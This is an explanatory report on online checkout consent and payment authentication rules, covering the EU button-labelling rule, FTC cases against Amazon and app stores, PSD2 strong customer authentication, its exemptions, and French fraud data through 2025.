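The EU's Consumer Rights Directive, which has applied since June 2014, requires online shops to make sure that customers explicitly acknowledge that they are taking on an obligation to pay. If customers order by pressing a button, it must carry the words "order with obligation to pay" or something equally clear. The shop must also show the main features of the goods and the total price immediately before the customer orders. If the label is missing, the contract does not bind the customer.

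Customers can use this sanction as a defence without waiting for a regulator to investigate. In a 2022 case about a hotel booking, the Court of Justice of the European Union made the rule stricter by holding that only the words on the button count, not the surrounding page.

Amazon's Dash button was a small plastic device with a brand's logo, which a customer could stick to a washing machine and press to reorder detergent. A consumer association in North Rhine-Westphalia sued, and in January 2019 the Higher Regional Court of Munich ruled against Amazon because the device did not state that pressing it created an obligation to pay, and customers did not see the product and price immediately before ordering. The court also objected to terms that let Amazon change the price or send a substitute. Customers could check and cancel the order in an app afterwards, but the law required Amazon to inform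 them before they ordered.

Amazon stopped selling the buttons worldwide within weeks. It said customers had moved to other ways of reordering, so the ruling may not have been the main reason. Some of those, such as printers that order their own ink, don't require the customer to press anything.

An agent creates a different problem from the Dash button. It can press a correctly labelled button on an ordinary shop's page without any person reading the label. The directive's drafters had a human customer in mind, and it is unclear whether an agent's click counts as the customer's explicit acknowledgement. The new public rules for agents will have to deal with this.

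### Easy to join Amazon Prime, hard to leave

The FTC sued Amazon again in June 2023, over Prime, its paid membership. The agency alleged that Amazon signed people up during checkout without their informed consent and made it difficult to cancel. Amazon's internal name for the cancellation process was "Iliad", after Homer's epic about the Trojan War. By the FTC's count, cancelling took at least six clicks across four pages with 15 options. The FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction* (2023) also named individual executives as defendants.

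The case relied partly on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, a 2010 law on subscriptions that continue until the customer cancels. Sellers must disclose the terms before they take billing details, get express informed consent before they charge, and provide a simple way to stop. In September 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington (2025) granted part of the FTC's request for judgment before trial. Eight days later the parties filed a settlement. Without admitting wrongdoing, Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, to offer a clear button for declining Prime, and to make cancelling easy.

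Amazon spent years removing steps from buying while making customers who wanted to stop paying confirm their decision repeatedly, and both designs made money. Agent providers will be tempted to do the same with standing mandates, which would earn them more if people could create one with a sentence but had to use a settings menu to end it. The Apple order addresses this by requiring an "immediate means" of reaching the controls for withdrawing consent.

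### How much enforcement achieved

The Associated Press reported that by November 2016 Apple, Google and Amazon all required a password for in-app purchases unless the customer had chosen to buy without one. Their stores had previously charged parents without asking them, and the change came slowly.

| Company | Start of the problem | Order or judgment | Time between | Refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
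| Apple | March 2011 at the latest | March 2014 | 3 years | At least $32.5 million |
| Google | March 2011 | December 2014 | 3 years 9 months | At least $19 million |
| Amazon (in-app) | November 2011 | April 2016 | 4 years 5 months | Up to $70 million |
| Epic Games | January 2017 | March 2023 | 6 years 2 months | $245 million |

Apple's starting date is when the FTC's count of complaints begins, and Epic's is the start of the refund period given in Wccftech's *Epic Games is Now Required to Pay $245 Million in FTC Order*.

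## Europe's strong customer authentication: the rule, its cost and its effect on fraud

The European Union's second payment services directive (PSD2) requires all payment providers to use strong customer authentication (SCA). The American orders, by contrast, each bound one company and came after parents had lost money. SCA has applied since 14 September 2019 to most payments that people start electronically in the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Britain kept the requirement when it left the EU. For online card purchases, however, regulators delayed full enforcement until 2021 in the EU and 2022 in Britain.

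### Two elements, and a code for one payment

PSD2 requires elements from at least two of three categories, which DLA Piper's *EBA opinion on the elements of strong customer authentication under PSD2* lists as knowledge, possession and inherence. Knowledge is a secret the buyer remembers, such as a PIN. Possession is an object only the buyer has, such as a phone registered with the bank. Inherence is a bodily trait, such as a fingerprint. A password plus a PIN fails because both are knowledge. The two elements must also be independent, so that a thief who obtains one does not automatically obtain the other.

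In June 2019 the European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts the technical standards under PSD2, issued an opinion on which methods count as strong customer authentication. It rejected the number and security code printed on a card, which shops had always asked for, because anyone who has seen the card can copy them. A checkout that asked for nothing else needed a new step.

Online payments also require dynamic linking, which ties each authentication code to one amount and one payee, according to the EBA and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*. If a criminal changes €138 to €1,380 after the buyer has approved the payment, or redirects the money to another account, the code no longer matches and the payment fails. Apple's old 15-minute window, in which one password covered any number of purchases, would not meet this requirement, because each charge needs its own code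 unless an exemption covers it.

Dynamic linking covers the shop and the total but not the goods. If an AI agent buys trail shoes instead of road shoes from the same shop at the same price, the code is still valid. With the overnight instruction to buy shoes "when they drop below $150", the final price and perhaps the shop are still unknown when the buyer goes to bed, so there is nothing to link the code to.

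### The two routes through 3-D Secure

PSD2 doesn't prescribe a technology. For online card payments, the industry mostly relied on a newer version of 3-D Secure that lets the issuer decide whether to involve the buyer.

Suppose somebody in Dublin is paying €138 for shoes. Before requesting approval for the payment, the merchant's software sends a message through the card network to the bank that issued the card. The message contains the amount, the merchant's name, the delivery address and details of the buyer's phone or computer. The bank's software compares these details with its records of the customer.

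If the phone, the address and the size of the purchase look familiar, the issuer can accept the payment as genuine straight away. It returns a cryptographic value, which the merchant attaches to its request for bank approval. The buyer sees at most a loading icon. The industry calls this the frictionless flow.

If something looks unusual, or the rules require it, the issuer sends a challenge. The buyer's banking app opens and shows the shop's name and €138, and the buyer approves with a fingerprint. The phone counts as the possession factor and the fingerprint as the inherence factor. The issuer then returns the same kind of value, and the merchant carries on as before. The issuer can still decline the payment afterwards on either route, for example because the account is empty.

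Only the challenge produces the two elements that strong customer authentication requires. On the frictionless route, the issuer reviews data about the buyer without asking the buyer to prove anything, so European law permits this route only where an exemption applies or the payment falls outside the rule.

A sale can fail at the challenge for many reasons. The buyer's phone may be in another room, the text message may not arrive, or the banking app may need an update first. The merchant's page may time out while the buyer looks for a password. The buyer may also see €138 on the screen and decide that the shoes are too expensive. The merchant records an unfinished payment in each case and often can't tell a technical fault from a change of mind.

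### How the deadline moved

Many businesses were unaware of SCA or unprepared for it. In 2018, Mastercard's *Business and retailers should prepare to deliver strong customer authentication* reported that, in a small group of European online merchants, 75% were potentially unaware of the new 3-D Secure and only 14% already supported SCA. In 2019, Stripe's *SCA study forecasts €57 billion loss in economic activity in Europe* found that only half of businesses expected to comply by September. Among those with fewer than 100 employees, three in five had not heard of SCA, would miss the deadline or didn't know when they would be ready.

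The EBA's June 2019 opinion therefore allowed national authorities to relax enforcement and give firms limited extra time, without changing the law. *Nota informativa moratoria SCA EBA PSD2*, a note by the Spanish law firm ECIJA, records the EBA's reminder that liability for unauthorised payments applied without delay, so payment providers still had a financial reason to comply quickly.

Most of the card business then asked for longer:

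- In July a European association of payment providers for merchants requested 18 months, and up to 36 for difficult cases such as travel and hotels, to avoid "significant acceptance disruptions" (Finextra's *Payments lobby calls for 18 month delay to consumer authentication rules*).
- In September banks, payment companies, hotels and retailers joined Visa and Mastercard in a letter recommending 18 months across the EU, as nocash.ro's *Joint industry letter on PSD2-SCA implementation for cards* (2019) reported.
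- The technology industry's DIGITALEUROPE's *Position paper on SCA implementation* (2019) argued that both payment providers and merchants were behind, and that many of the merchants were small.

The European Banking Federation argued in *Card payments ecosystem requires 18 extra months for SCA* (2019) that SCA works only when the whole payment chain is ready. This is true of 3-D Secure. A shop that upgrades early gains little until issuers upgrade too, and an issuer can't challenge a buyer through a checkout that doesn't support 3-D Secure. But this also means every company has a reason to wait for the others, especially when the deadline is distant.

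Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, had already agreed an 18-month managed rollout in August 2019, an approach proposed by UK Finance, which represents British banks. The FCA cited the complexity of the requirements, the industry's lack of preparation and the possible effect on consumers. In the EU, a second EBA opinion in October set 31 December 2020 as the end of the leniency. In *Why businesses should treat the SCA delay as a warning, not a reprieve*, Cocoman (2019), Stripe's head of regulatory affairs, wrote that the original date had "passed with little disruption". This is weak evidence of SCA's effect, because regulators were not yet enforcing it.

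Covid-19 led to another round of requests for more time. In its *Correspondence with European Commission and European Banking Authority on SCA Deadline* (2020), the Merchant Risk Council, whose members included large online retailers, asked for six more months. The council said that its members' tests had found faults throughout the payment chain, that smaller merchants couldn't afford such tests, and that staff were ill or on furlough just as online orders rose. Video Games Europe's *Joint industry letter on SCA* (2020) added that companies had moved resources to other work, which slowed the adoption of the new 3-D Secure.

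The European Commission refused. Eric Ducoulombier, who headed its retail payments unit, replied that the market had known the rules since at least November 2017, and that the growth of online shopping made strong authentication more necessary. The merchants wrote back that many of them already complied and that the problems lay "somewhere in the ecosystem". Ducoulombier answered that it was "a bit disturbing" to hear from every member of that ecosystem "that the problem always lies somewhere else".

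The EU kept to its date, although some national authorities considered phasing in the checks in early 2021, starting with large payments, according to Banco de España's *Supervision Report 2021*. The FCA extended Britain's deadline twice more, first by six months because of the pandemic, as Computer Weekly reported, and then by another six, to 14 March 2022 (FCA's *Deadline extension for Strong Customer Authentication*). Full enforcement came about 15 months late in the EU and 30 months late in Britain.

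By spring 2021, 99% of EU merchants could support SCA and 94% of payment cards were ready for it, according to Financial Institutions News' *EBA reports on industry readiness for SCA* (2021). EBA's *Report on the data provided by PSPs on their readiness* warns that the figures may be inaccurate for some countries, partly because providers interpreted the questions differently. Even so, support was nearly universal within months of a deadline that the Commission had refused to move.

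In its letters, the industry asked for more time but not for repeal. This may be partly because SCA removes much of the competitive pressure that spread one-click checkout. The issuer must refuse an online payment made without the required authentication, so a merchant that skips the step on its own loses the sale.

### What it cost merchants

The best-known estimate of the rule's cost is a forecast by 451 Research for Stripe that Europe would lose €57 billion of economic activity in the first 12 months because fewer checkouts would end in a payment. Rolfe's *The impact of SCA* puts this loss at nearly 10% of the €592 billion of online sales expected in the EU in 2019. The law firm Pinsent Masons passed on a warning that 25% or 30% of e-commerce transactions could fail immediately after the rule took effect. Both figures assumed that the rule would start suddenly in September 2019 with half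 the market unprepared, which did not happen.

Forter, a fraud-prevention company, later reported revenue losses of up to 8 to 10%. Forter and Stripe both sell software that helps merchants lose fewer sales to authentication, so both benefit from large estimates. Their estimates could still be right, because they process many payments and can see which ones fail. But they can choose which merchants, countries and months to report, and an "up to" figure describes the worst of them.

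Public data on abandoned checkouts are thinner. The fraud reports that PSD2 requires payment providers to send regulators every six months do not cover them. The EBA's readiness figures are indirect evidence. In spring 2021, only 82% of payment users had enrolled in an SCA method, so almost one in five could not have passed a challenge. That share must have fallen as banks enrolled more customers, and it probably included a disproportionate number of people who rarely shop online.

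The Merchant Risk Council asked regulators to benchmark the rule's effect country by country before enforcing it. It also described a customer who arrived to collect a grocery order and found nothing there because the payment had failed that day. The FCA expected banks to give people other ways to authenticate if they needed them.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the missing numbers. According to the EBA and ECB, fraud made up 0.091% of the value of remote card payments in 2024, or €910 per €1 million of sales. Suppose the rate would have been twice as high without SCA, so that SCA prevented another €910 of fraud. A merchant with a 10% margin loses €910 of profit when it loses €9,100 of sales. On these assumptions, SCA costs more in lost profit than it saves in fraud if it drives away more than 0.91% of sales, or about one sale in 110. If it really drove away 8% of sales, the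 merchant would lose €8,000 of profit, almost nine times the saving.

This calculation exaggerates the cost to merchants as a group, because a buyer whose payment fails may try another card or buy from a different shop. It also leaves out the hours that fraud victims spend on the phone to their banks, and any growth in fraud that SCA prevented. Still, it suggests that a conversion loss too small for most shops to notice could cancel the direct financial benefit, which helps explain why merchants cared so much about the exemptions.

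### What happened to fraud

Fraud fell while the industry was introducing SCA. The EBA (2022) reported that the number of fraudulent online card payments dropped by about 50% in issuers' data and 40% in acquirers' between December 2020 and April 2021. The EBA (2021) said only that the fall "coincided" with the introduction of SCA. December is the busiest month for online shopping, so the number of frauds would probably have fallen by April anyway.

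The 2025 joint report has much fuller data, covering 2022 to 2024. Fraudulent payments in the EEA totalled €4.2 billion in 2024, up 17% from 2023, but stayed at about 0.002% of all payments by value. Payment providers recorded losses of about €3.8 billion that year, after some recoveries.

| Type of payment | Fraudulent payments, 2024 | Fraud rate by value | Fraud rate with SCA, inside the EEA | Customers' share of losses |
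|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit transfers (bank transfers) | €2.5 billion | 0.001% | Higher than without SCA | 85% |
| Cards | €1.3 billion | 0.033% | About half the rate without SCA | 38% |
| E-money (such as prepaid balances) | About €0.1 billion | 0.018% | Lower than without SCA | 26% |

The rest of the €4.2 billion was fraud in direct debits and cash withdrawals. When card payments went to a merchant's bank outside the EEA, the fraud rate without SCA was three times the rate with it by value, and four times by number of payments. The EBA and ECB also found that card fraud, as a share of payment value, was 17 times as high when the payee was outside the EEA as when it was in the cardholder's own country. Banks outside the EEA are not required to apply SCA and often don't.

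### Why the comparison is not a clean experiment

To measure the effect of SCA properly, an issuer would have to challenge a random sample of payments and compare fraud on those with fraud on the rest. In practice, payment providers choose which payments to challenge and criminals choose which to attack, so a difference in fraud rates may not be due to SCA alone.

Providers skip SCA where they expect little fraud and use it where they are suspicious, which tends to make it look worse than it is. These choices are probably why credit transfers with SCA have more fraud than those without. Many transfers without SCA go between accounts held by the same person or through secure corporate systems, and thieves have little to gain from either.

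Criminals' choices have the opposite effect. A thief with stolen card numbers will try them where SCA isn't applied, so fraud concentrates in those payments. If regulators required SCA there too, some of these thieves would give up and others would switch to a different method, so total fraud would fall by less than the difference between the two fraud rates implies.

The card figures also combine in-store and online payments. A contactless payment usually counts as one without SCA, and a chip-and-PIN payment counts as one with it. Fraud is 13 times as common, by value, in remote card payments as in those made in person. The twofold gap in the table is therefore a poor guide to how much a challenge reduces fraud at an online checkout. In earlier data on remote card payments alone, the EBA found that fraud was three times as high by value, and five times as high by number, without SCA as with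 it.

The figure of 17 needs the most care, because it compares payments abroad with payments at home. About 70% of card fraud by value crosses a border, and about 30% leaves the EEA, so roughly 40% goes from one EEA country to another. Combining these shares with the fraud rates in the joint report gives an approximate picture:

| Where the payee is | Share of card payments by value | Share of card fraud by value | Fraud rate compared with domestic |
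|---|---|---|---|
| Same country | About 75% | About 30% | 1 |
| Another EEA country | About 20% | About 40% | About 5 times |
| Outside the EEA | Just over 4% | About 30% | 17 times |

Payments between EEA countries have about five times the fraud rate of domestic payments, even though the SCA rules apply to them. Payments that leave the EEA have between three and four times as much fraud as payments between EEA countries. This difference is still large, and it is a more plausible upper limit for what the lack of an SCA requirement could explain.

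Even this ratio can't be due to SCA alone. The joint report shows that card payments to payees outside the EEA had unusually high fraud rates even when the buyer authenticated. Cyprus Mail's *Card fraud drives surge in Cyprus payment scams* (2026) reports that card fraud in Cyprus was about 24 times more likely in cross-border payments than in domestic ones, which the central bank blamed on differences in regulation and poor cooperation between payment providers.

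The evidence makes it likely that SCA reduces fraud with stolen card details by a good deal, though the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The gap appears in every period from 2022 to 2024, inside and outside the EEA, and by both value and number.

### When the account holder approves the fraud

A caller claiming to work in a bank's fraud department tells a customer that their savings are in danger and asks them to move €5,000 to a "safe account". The customer opens the banking app on a registered phone, sees the correct amount and the account number the caller gave, and approves the transfer with a fingerprint. The phone and fingerprint are both genuine, and the authentication code matches the payment. SCA has correctly confirmed that the account holder is making the transfer, but the criminal has tricked them into making it.

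The EBA and ECB call this manipulation of the payer. Its share of fraudulent credit transfers by value rose from 65% in 2023 to 74% in 2024. Its value rose from roughly €1.3 billion to €1.9 billion, while other credit-transfer fraud fell slightly. Some criminals may have turned to persuasion because SCA had blocked easier methods, but the figures don't distinguish this effect from the general growth of scams on social media.

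Manipulation is less of a problem with cards, accounting for about 9% of remote card fraud by value in 2024. Typically, a thief who already has the card details starts a purchase and then persuades the cardholder to approve it, perhaps by saying that the approval will cancel a suspicious payment. Dynamic linking can help the cardholder notice the fraud because the screen shows a shop and a price, but only if the cardholder reads the screen and believes it over what the thief says on the phone.

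Authentication can also count against a fraud victim afterwards. Customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent credit transfers in 2024, which the EBA (2025) attributes mainly to scams that tricked them into starting the payment. The joint report suggests that some banks may treat every payment that passed SCA as authorised by the customer. It notes that authentication doesn't automatically establish authorisation in law, but a customer who used a fingerprint will find it harder to argue that they didn't authorise the payment. If an AI agent's provider collected a fingerprint for each purchase, it would hold the same kind of evidence, even when the buyer had misunderstood what the agent was buying.

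Asking for a second fingerprint would not have protected the customer in the example, but checking the recipient might have. Since 9 October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer Verification of Payee, which compares the name the customer enters with the name on the receiving account and warns of a mismatch before the transfer. It will not stop every scam, because a skilled caller can prepare the victim for the warning.

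It is too early to judge the effect of the new check, because it was compulsory for less than three months of 2025. Payment fraud losses in Ireland rose by more than a quarter that year, to €180 million (The Irish Times, *Central Bank records sharp jump in fraudulent payments to €180m*, 2026). The share of people in Ireland who said they had been defrauded rose from 3.9% in 2019 to more than 10% in 2025 (The Irish Times, *Banks must do more to protect Irish customers from scams, regulator says*, 2026).

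## Exemptions from strong customer authentication and how they were used

European merchants have never had to send every buyer through SCA. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), which sets the technical rules for SCA under PSD2, lists exemptions that let a payment provider skip it. Other payments fall outside the requirement, such as those the merchant initiates or those where the merchant's bank is outside the EEA. Exemptions have conditions that somebody can check, but payments have sometimes been treated as outside the requirement on the basis of little more than how they were labelled.

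A shop that wants an exemption must ask its acquirer, which attaches the request to the payment message for the issuer to decide. The regulation allows but doesn't require providers to skip SCA, so the issuer can still challenge the buyer.

The EBA and ECB point out that a provider that uses an exemption takes on liability for unauthorised payments. If the issuer chose to skip SCA, it must refund the customer unless the customer acted fraudulently. If the acquirer chose to skip it, the acquirer must compensate the issuer, and usually passes the cost on to the merchant under their contract. A merchant that asks for an exemption therefore accepts more of the fraud risk in return for a better chance of completing the sale.

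| Route | Main condition | Who can use it | Who usually bears the fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contactless payment in a shop | Up to €50, with a running limit | Issuer or acquirer | Whichever skipped SCA |
| Transport or parking machine | No staff at the terminal | Issuer or acquirer | Whichever skipped SCA |
| Low-value online payment | Up to €30, with a running limit | Issuer or acquirer | Whichever skipped SCA |
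| Trusted beneficiary | The buyer has put the payee on a list at their bank | Issuer | Issuer |
| Recurring payment | Same payee and same amount each time | Issuer or acquirer | Whichever skipped SCA |
| Transaction risk analysis (TRA) | Low-risk payment, and a provider with little fraud | Issuer or acquirer | Whichever skipped SCA |
| Merchant-initiated transaction (MIT) | An earlier mandate, approved with SCA | Merchant, through its acquirer | Merchant, after a chargeback |
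| Mail or telephone order | The buyer gives card details by post or phone | Merchant, through its acquirer | Merchant, after a chargeback |
| Acquirer outside the EEA | Location of the acquirer | Merchant, by its choice of acquirer | Depends on the card network's rules |

Two more exemptions cover transfers between a customer's own accounts at one bank and secure payment systems for companies.

### Small payments, trusted shops and fixed subscriptions

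The low-value exemption covers online payments of up to €30. The provider must also cap the exempt payments made since the buyer last passed SCA, and can choose to cap them at €100 in total or at five payments. Amazon's $20 password threshold had no cumulative limit. Under the European rule, a child making one small purchase after another would soon be asked to authenticate.

A thief can still spend roughly €150 on each stolen card number in payments of €30. The cap on the number of payments limits the loss on each card, but not how many cards a thief can try. In the second half of 2024, fraud was about 0.11% of the value of these payments, slightly above the 0.091% for all remote card payments that year.

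Contactless payments have a similar design, with a limit of €50 per tap and a cumulative limit of either €150 or five taps, but their fraud rate is much lower. It was 0.009% in 2025, compared with 0.011% for all in-person card payments, according to OSMP's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026), the annual report of France's payment security observatory. A thief needs the actual card to make a contactless payment, but can buy copied card numbers by the thousand for payments that require only the number.

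The trusted-beneficiary exemption comes closest to one-click checkout. A buyer uses SCA once to put a shop on a list at their bank, and can then buy there without a challenge. The regulation sets no limit on the amount, so a thief who gets into the buyer's account at that shop could place large orders. Hardly anyone uses this exemption for card payments. One likely reason is that the bank holds the list, so a merchant can't add itself. The fraud rate on these card payments fell from 0.19% in the second half of 2022 to 0.02% two years later. Bank transfers to trusted beneficiaries had more fraud than average, perhaps because a scammer has to persuade the victim only once to add an account.

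The recurring-payment exemption applies only if the amount stays the same. A €12 monthly subscription qualifies after SCA on the first payment, but an electricity bill that changes each month does not. Merchants whose charges vary generally use merchant-initiated transactions (MITs) instead. If the seller raises the price of a subscription, the buyer must authenticate again. The exemption has no end date, so somebody who has forgotten a subscription can go on paying for years without another check.

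### Transaction risk analysis

TRA is the most common exemption for online card payments. The provider's software scores each payment in real time, using the customer's past spending, the device and the location, among other things. It can't exempt a payment that shows a warning sign, such as malware or an abnormal spending pattern. The size of payment that a provider may exempt then depends on its own fraud rate:

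| Provider's fraud rate on remote card payments | Largest payment it may exempt |
|---|---|
| 0.01% or less | €500 |
| 0.06% or less | €250 |
| 0.13% or less | €100 |
| Above 0.13% | None |

The provider calculates its fraud rate by dividing the value of its unauthorised or fraudulent remote card payments by the value of all its remote card payments over the last 90 days. Both figures include payments that passed SCA and payments the provider exempted. Fraud counts even if the provider recovers the money.

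Suppose an acquirer handles €1 billion of remote card payments in a quarter, of which €500,000 are fraudulent. Its fraud rate is 0.05%, so it may exempt payments of up to €250. If fraud rises to €800,000, the rate is 0.08% and the limit drops to €100. To exempt payments of €500, the acquirer would have to keep fraud at or below €100,000. If fraud exceeded €1.3 million, it could not use the transaction risk analysis (TRA) exemption at all.

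The acquirer must tell its regulator as soon as it exceeds a ceiling, but it has to stop using the higher limit only after two consecutive quarters above that ceiling. It can start again after one quarter at or below the ceiling. Auditors check the calculation every year, and an outside auditor must do so in the first year and at least every three years after that.

This gives the acquirer a commercial reason to prevent fraud. Suppose that payments between €100 and €250 make up €150 million of its quarterly total, and that challenging them would lose 2% of these sales. Its merchants would lose €3 million in sales, or €300,000 in profit at a 10% margin. That equals the extra fraud that took the acquirer over the ceiling, and the merchants could avoid the loss by moving to a competitor with less fraud.

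The ceilings are also strict enough to limit which payments providers can exempt. The French figures for online payments that SCA covers imply an average fraud rate of 0.08% to 0.09% in 2025. A provider with that rate could exempt payments only up to €100.

Acquirers can stretch TRA in at least two ways. One is to average low-fraud merchants with high-fraud ones. Suppose €900 million of the acquirer's volume comes from grocers with 0.02% fraud and €100 million from ticket sellers with 0.32%. Total fraud is still €500,000, so the acquirer may exempt ticket sales up to €250, although the ticket sellers' own fraud rate is more than double the highest ceiling. Each sale must still pass the risk score, which limits fraud if the score is accurate.

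The formula for an acquirer's fraud rate under the transaction risk analysis exemption counts only payments made with strong customer authentication or under an exemption, and merchant-initiated transactions are neither. As the regulation is worded, an acquirer that lets a merchant label a risky online order as merchant-initiated avoids the authentication challenge and keeps any resulting fraud out of that rate.

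### Payments outside the rule

A merchant-initiated transaction (MIT) is a payment that the merchant triggers under an earlier mandate, without the buyer's involvement. Instalments, variable subscriptions and charges linked to hotel reservations often work this way. The buyer must pass SCA when approving the mandate, and no exemption applies to that step. In an example from France's payment security observatory, the OSMP (2024), a travel agency selling a €2,100 holiday in four instalments must have the buyer authenticate the full amount when booking. A shoe order that an AI agent places overnight looks similar, but whether the law treats it the same way is a separate question.

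A merchant with a saved card can easily abuse this route. The buyer is at the checkout and presses "buy", but the merchant sends the payment as an MIT, so no challenge appears. A chaining reference, a code that links each MIT to the mandate the buyer approved, is the protection against this. OSMP's *Fraud prevention measures on remote card payments outside 3-D Secure* (2024) explains that an issuer can see immediately if the reference is missing, but can't tell in real time whether it leads to a genuine mandate, so it has to compare its records afterwards.

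The rule doesn't cover mail and telephone orders because the buyer doesn't place them electronically. An employee types the card number into a terminal, which gives dishonest staff a chance to copy it. A website can avoid the rule by coding its online orders as telephone orders.

If the acquirer is outside the EEA, European law can't require it to support SCA. A seller with companies in several countries could in principle choose such an acquirer to avoid challenges. The French observatory found that payments through these acquirers made up 1% of the value of online card payments but 12% of the fraud, with a fraud rate of nearly 2%.

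### How much each route carries

In 2024, buyers passed SCA for about 64% of electronic card payments by value but only 40% by number. Contactless payments explain much of the gap. For remote card payments alone, the EBA and ECB break down those made without SCA by reason. These are the figures for the second half of 2024:

| Reason for not using SCA | Share by number | Fraud rate by value |
|---|---|---|
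| TRA | 31% | 0.08% |
| MIT | 21% | 0.12% |
| Low value | 14% | 0.11% |
| Recurring payment | 7% | 0.13% |
| Trusted beneficiary | 2% at most | 0.02% |
| Other | 25% | 0.16% |

A quarter of the payments are in "other", the category with the most fraud. That category includes payments through acquirers outside the EEA, but the EBA and ECB thought it large enough to justify investigating whether providers were applying SCA correctly.

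The French data answer part of that question because the OSMP separates lawful exemptions from payments that broke the rules. The table covers cards issued in France, and every row except the last covers online payments.

| Route | Value, 2025 | Fraud rate, 2024 | Fraud rate, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCA through 3-D Secure | €145.0 billion | 0.092% | 0.085% |
| SCA by other means, such as a phone wallet | €23.4 billion | 0.076% | 0.075% |
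| No SCA, through 3-D Secure | €44.1 billion | 0.054% | 0.052% |
| Exemption outside 3-D Secure | €6.3 billion | 0.171% | 0.085% |
| MIT | €37.9 billion | 0.314% | 0.222% |
| Acquirer outside the EEA | €2.3 billion | 1.957% | 1.435% |
| Breach of the SCA rules | €8.9 billion | 0.441% | 0.531% |
| Mail and telephone orders | €11.7 billion | 0.271% | 0.322% |

The third row consists mostly of payments that used an exemption, but it also includes some where the system failed or the buyer proved only one element. Payments in this row had less fraud than payments with SCA, as expected if providers exempt the safest ones. In 2024, payments exempted outside 3-D Secure had three times as much fraud as this group. This may be partly because the issuer receives less information about the buyer without 3-D Secure, but merchants that avoid it may also attract more fraud to begin with.

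### How France closed the routes outside 3-D Secure

French banks had previously enforced SCA by refusing payments. From 1 October 2020, according to the Banque de France, they rejected online payments above €2,000 that merchants sent outside 3-D Secure. The refusal was a "soft decline", which means the merchant could send the payment again through 3-D Secure. The buyer then sees a challenge unless the issuer accepts an exemption.

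Smaller payments could still go directly to the issuing bank for approval. The payment company Payplug says in its *OSMP plan* that some merchants and payment providers did this to avoid authentication and the cost of 3-D Secure. The OSMP also found merchants submitting ordinary online purchases as telephone orders, and warned that a dishonest merchant could reuse card details from an earlier sale to charge for goods it never delivered. In 2024, when the SCA rules had applied for five years, French cardholders made €12.1 billion of online payments that broke them, up 17% from 2023.

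In June 2024, the OSMP told issuers to refuse such payments above a limit, and then lowered the limit in steps:

| From | Limit per card, per merchant, in any 24 hours |
|---|---|
| 10 June 2024 | €500 |
| 9 September 2024 | €250 |
| 14 October 2024 | €100 |
| 10 February 2025 | €50 |
| 10 March 2025 | €30 |
| 10 April 2025 | €10 |
| 12 May 2025 | €1.01 |
| 12 January 2026 | €0.01 |

The limit applied to the total over 24 hours, so a merchant couldn't get round it by splitting a €400 order into 20 payments of €20. It did not apply to payments that the buyer had authenticated through a phone wallet, or to merchant-initiated transactions with a valid chaining reference. A charity could therefore still collect a €150 monthly donation.

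Merchant-initiated transactions (MITs) needed separate treatment because the buyer isn't there to answer an authentication challenge. The OSMP asked issuers to check chaining references afterwards and to apply the limit to merchants that kept sending invalid ones. It also gave merchants with many MITs and unusually high fraud a month to agree a plan with the Banque de France. If they didn't, issuers could start refusing their riskier payments.

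Discussions with these merchants suggested that a significant part of the recorded fraud might not be theft. A customer may see a charge, deny having subscribed and report it as fraud. The bank then usually refunds the customer and reclaims the money from the merchant. The true rate of theft on MITs is therefore probably lower than 0.222%, but nobody knows by how much.

Many of these customers had probably approved the mandate without understanding it, so asking for another fingerprint wouldn't settle the disputes. The OSMP instead wants the 3-D Secure screen to explain what the buyer is agreeing to. By the end of 2026, all the large French banking groups are due to let merchants show how often they will charge, how much, until when, and what the customer pays during a trial period. The American order against Apple required the company to show similar information next to its request for consent.

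### What happened to fraud and sales

Fraud on French cards used online fell from €375 million in 2024 to €332 million in 2025, although online spending grew by 11%. The OSMP credits its plan along with the efforts of the wider payments industry. The details suggest that the plan helped, but that the limits themselves explain only part of the fall:

| Route | Change in fraud, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
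| MIT | −€23 million |
| Exemptions outside 3-D Secure, and breaches | −€15 million |
| Acquirers outside the EEA | −€11 million |
| SCA through 3-D Secure | −€6 million |
| No SCA, through 3-D Secure | +€6 million |
| SCA by other means | +€6 million |

The limits applied directly to the €15 million in the second row. The larger fall in MIT fraud may be partly due to the work with high-fraud merchants, which the OSMP says produced its first results. The plan can explain only a little of the fall for acquirers outside the EEA, because the limits reached Britain and Switzerland in May 2025 and most of the world only in 2026.

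There is little sign that merchants responded by relabelling their online orders as MITs on a large scale. The value of MITs grew by 12% in 2025, compared with 10% the year before.

Many payments seem to have moved into 3-D Secure without a challenge. The number of online payments with SCA through 3-D Secure was almost the same in both years, at 1.15 billion. Payments through 3-D Secure without SCA rose from 0.90 billion to 1.28 billion, and their fraud rate did not increase. Payments with SCA by other means, such as a phone wallet, rose from 0.38 billion to 0.61 billion.

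These numbers are also the best available hint about conversion. The OSMP counts completed payments rather than abandoned checkouts, so its data don't directly show how many sales merchants lost. But online spending grew about as fast in 2025 as in 2024, and the number of people who passed a 3-D Secure challenge did not rise. A large loss of sales would probably have shown up in these figures, but a loss of 1% would not.

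The fraud rate on mail and telephone orders rose in 2025, because their value fell by 21% while fraud fell by only 7%. Issuers had applied a €500 limit to these orders since June 2024, with exceptions for some industries. Beau and Lasalle (2026) had reported in *Présentation des statistiques de fraude du premier semestre 2025* that the rate improved to 0.246% in the first half of the year, but the full-year rate was 0.322%. The OSMP plans to end almost all the industry exceptions by the end of 2026. A new system will also let a caller approve a telephone order in their banking app.

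### Whether the exemptions weakened the rule

It is easy to read the exemptions as the place where SCA eroded. Six in ten electronic card payments in the EEA go through without it, and remote payments without it generally have more fraud. But this puts very different payments together. In France in 2025, two groups of online payments without SCA were almost the same size:

| Payments without SCA | Value | Fraud | Fraud rate |
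|---|---|---|---|
| Through 3-D Secure, or under an exemption outside it | €50.4 billion | €28 million | 0.06% |
| MITs, acquirers outside the EEA, and breaches | €49.0 billion | €163 million | 0.33% |

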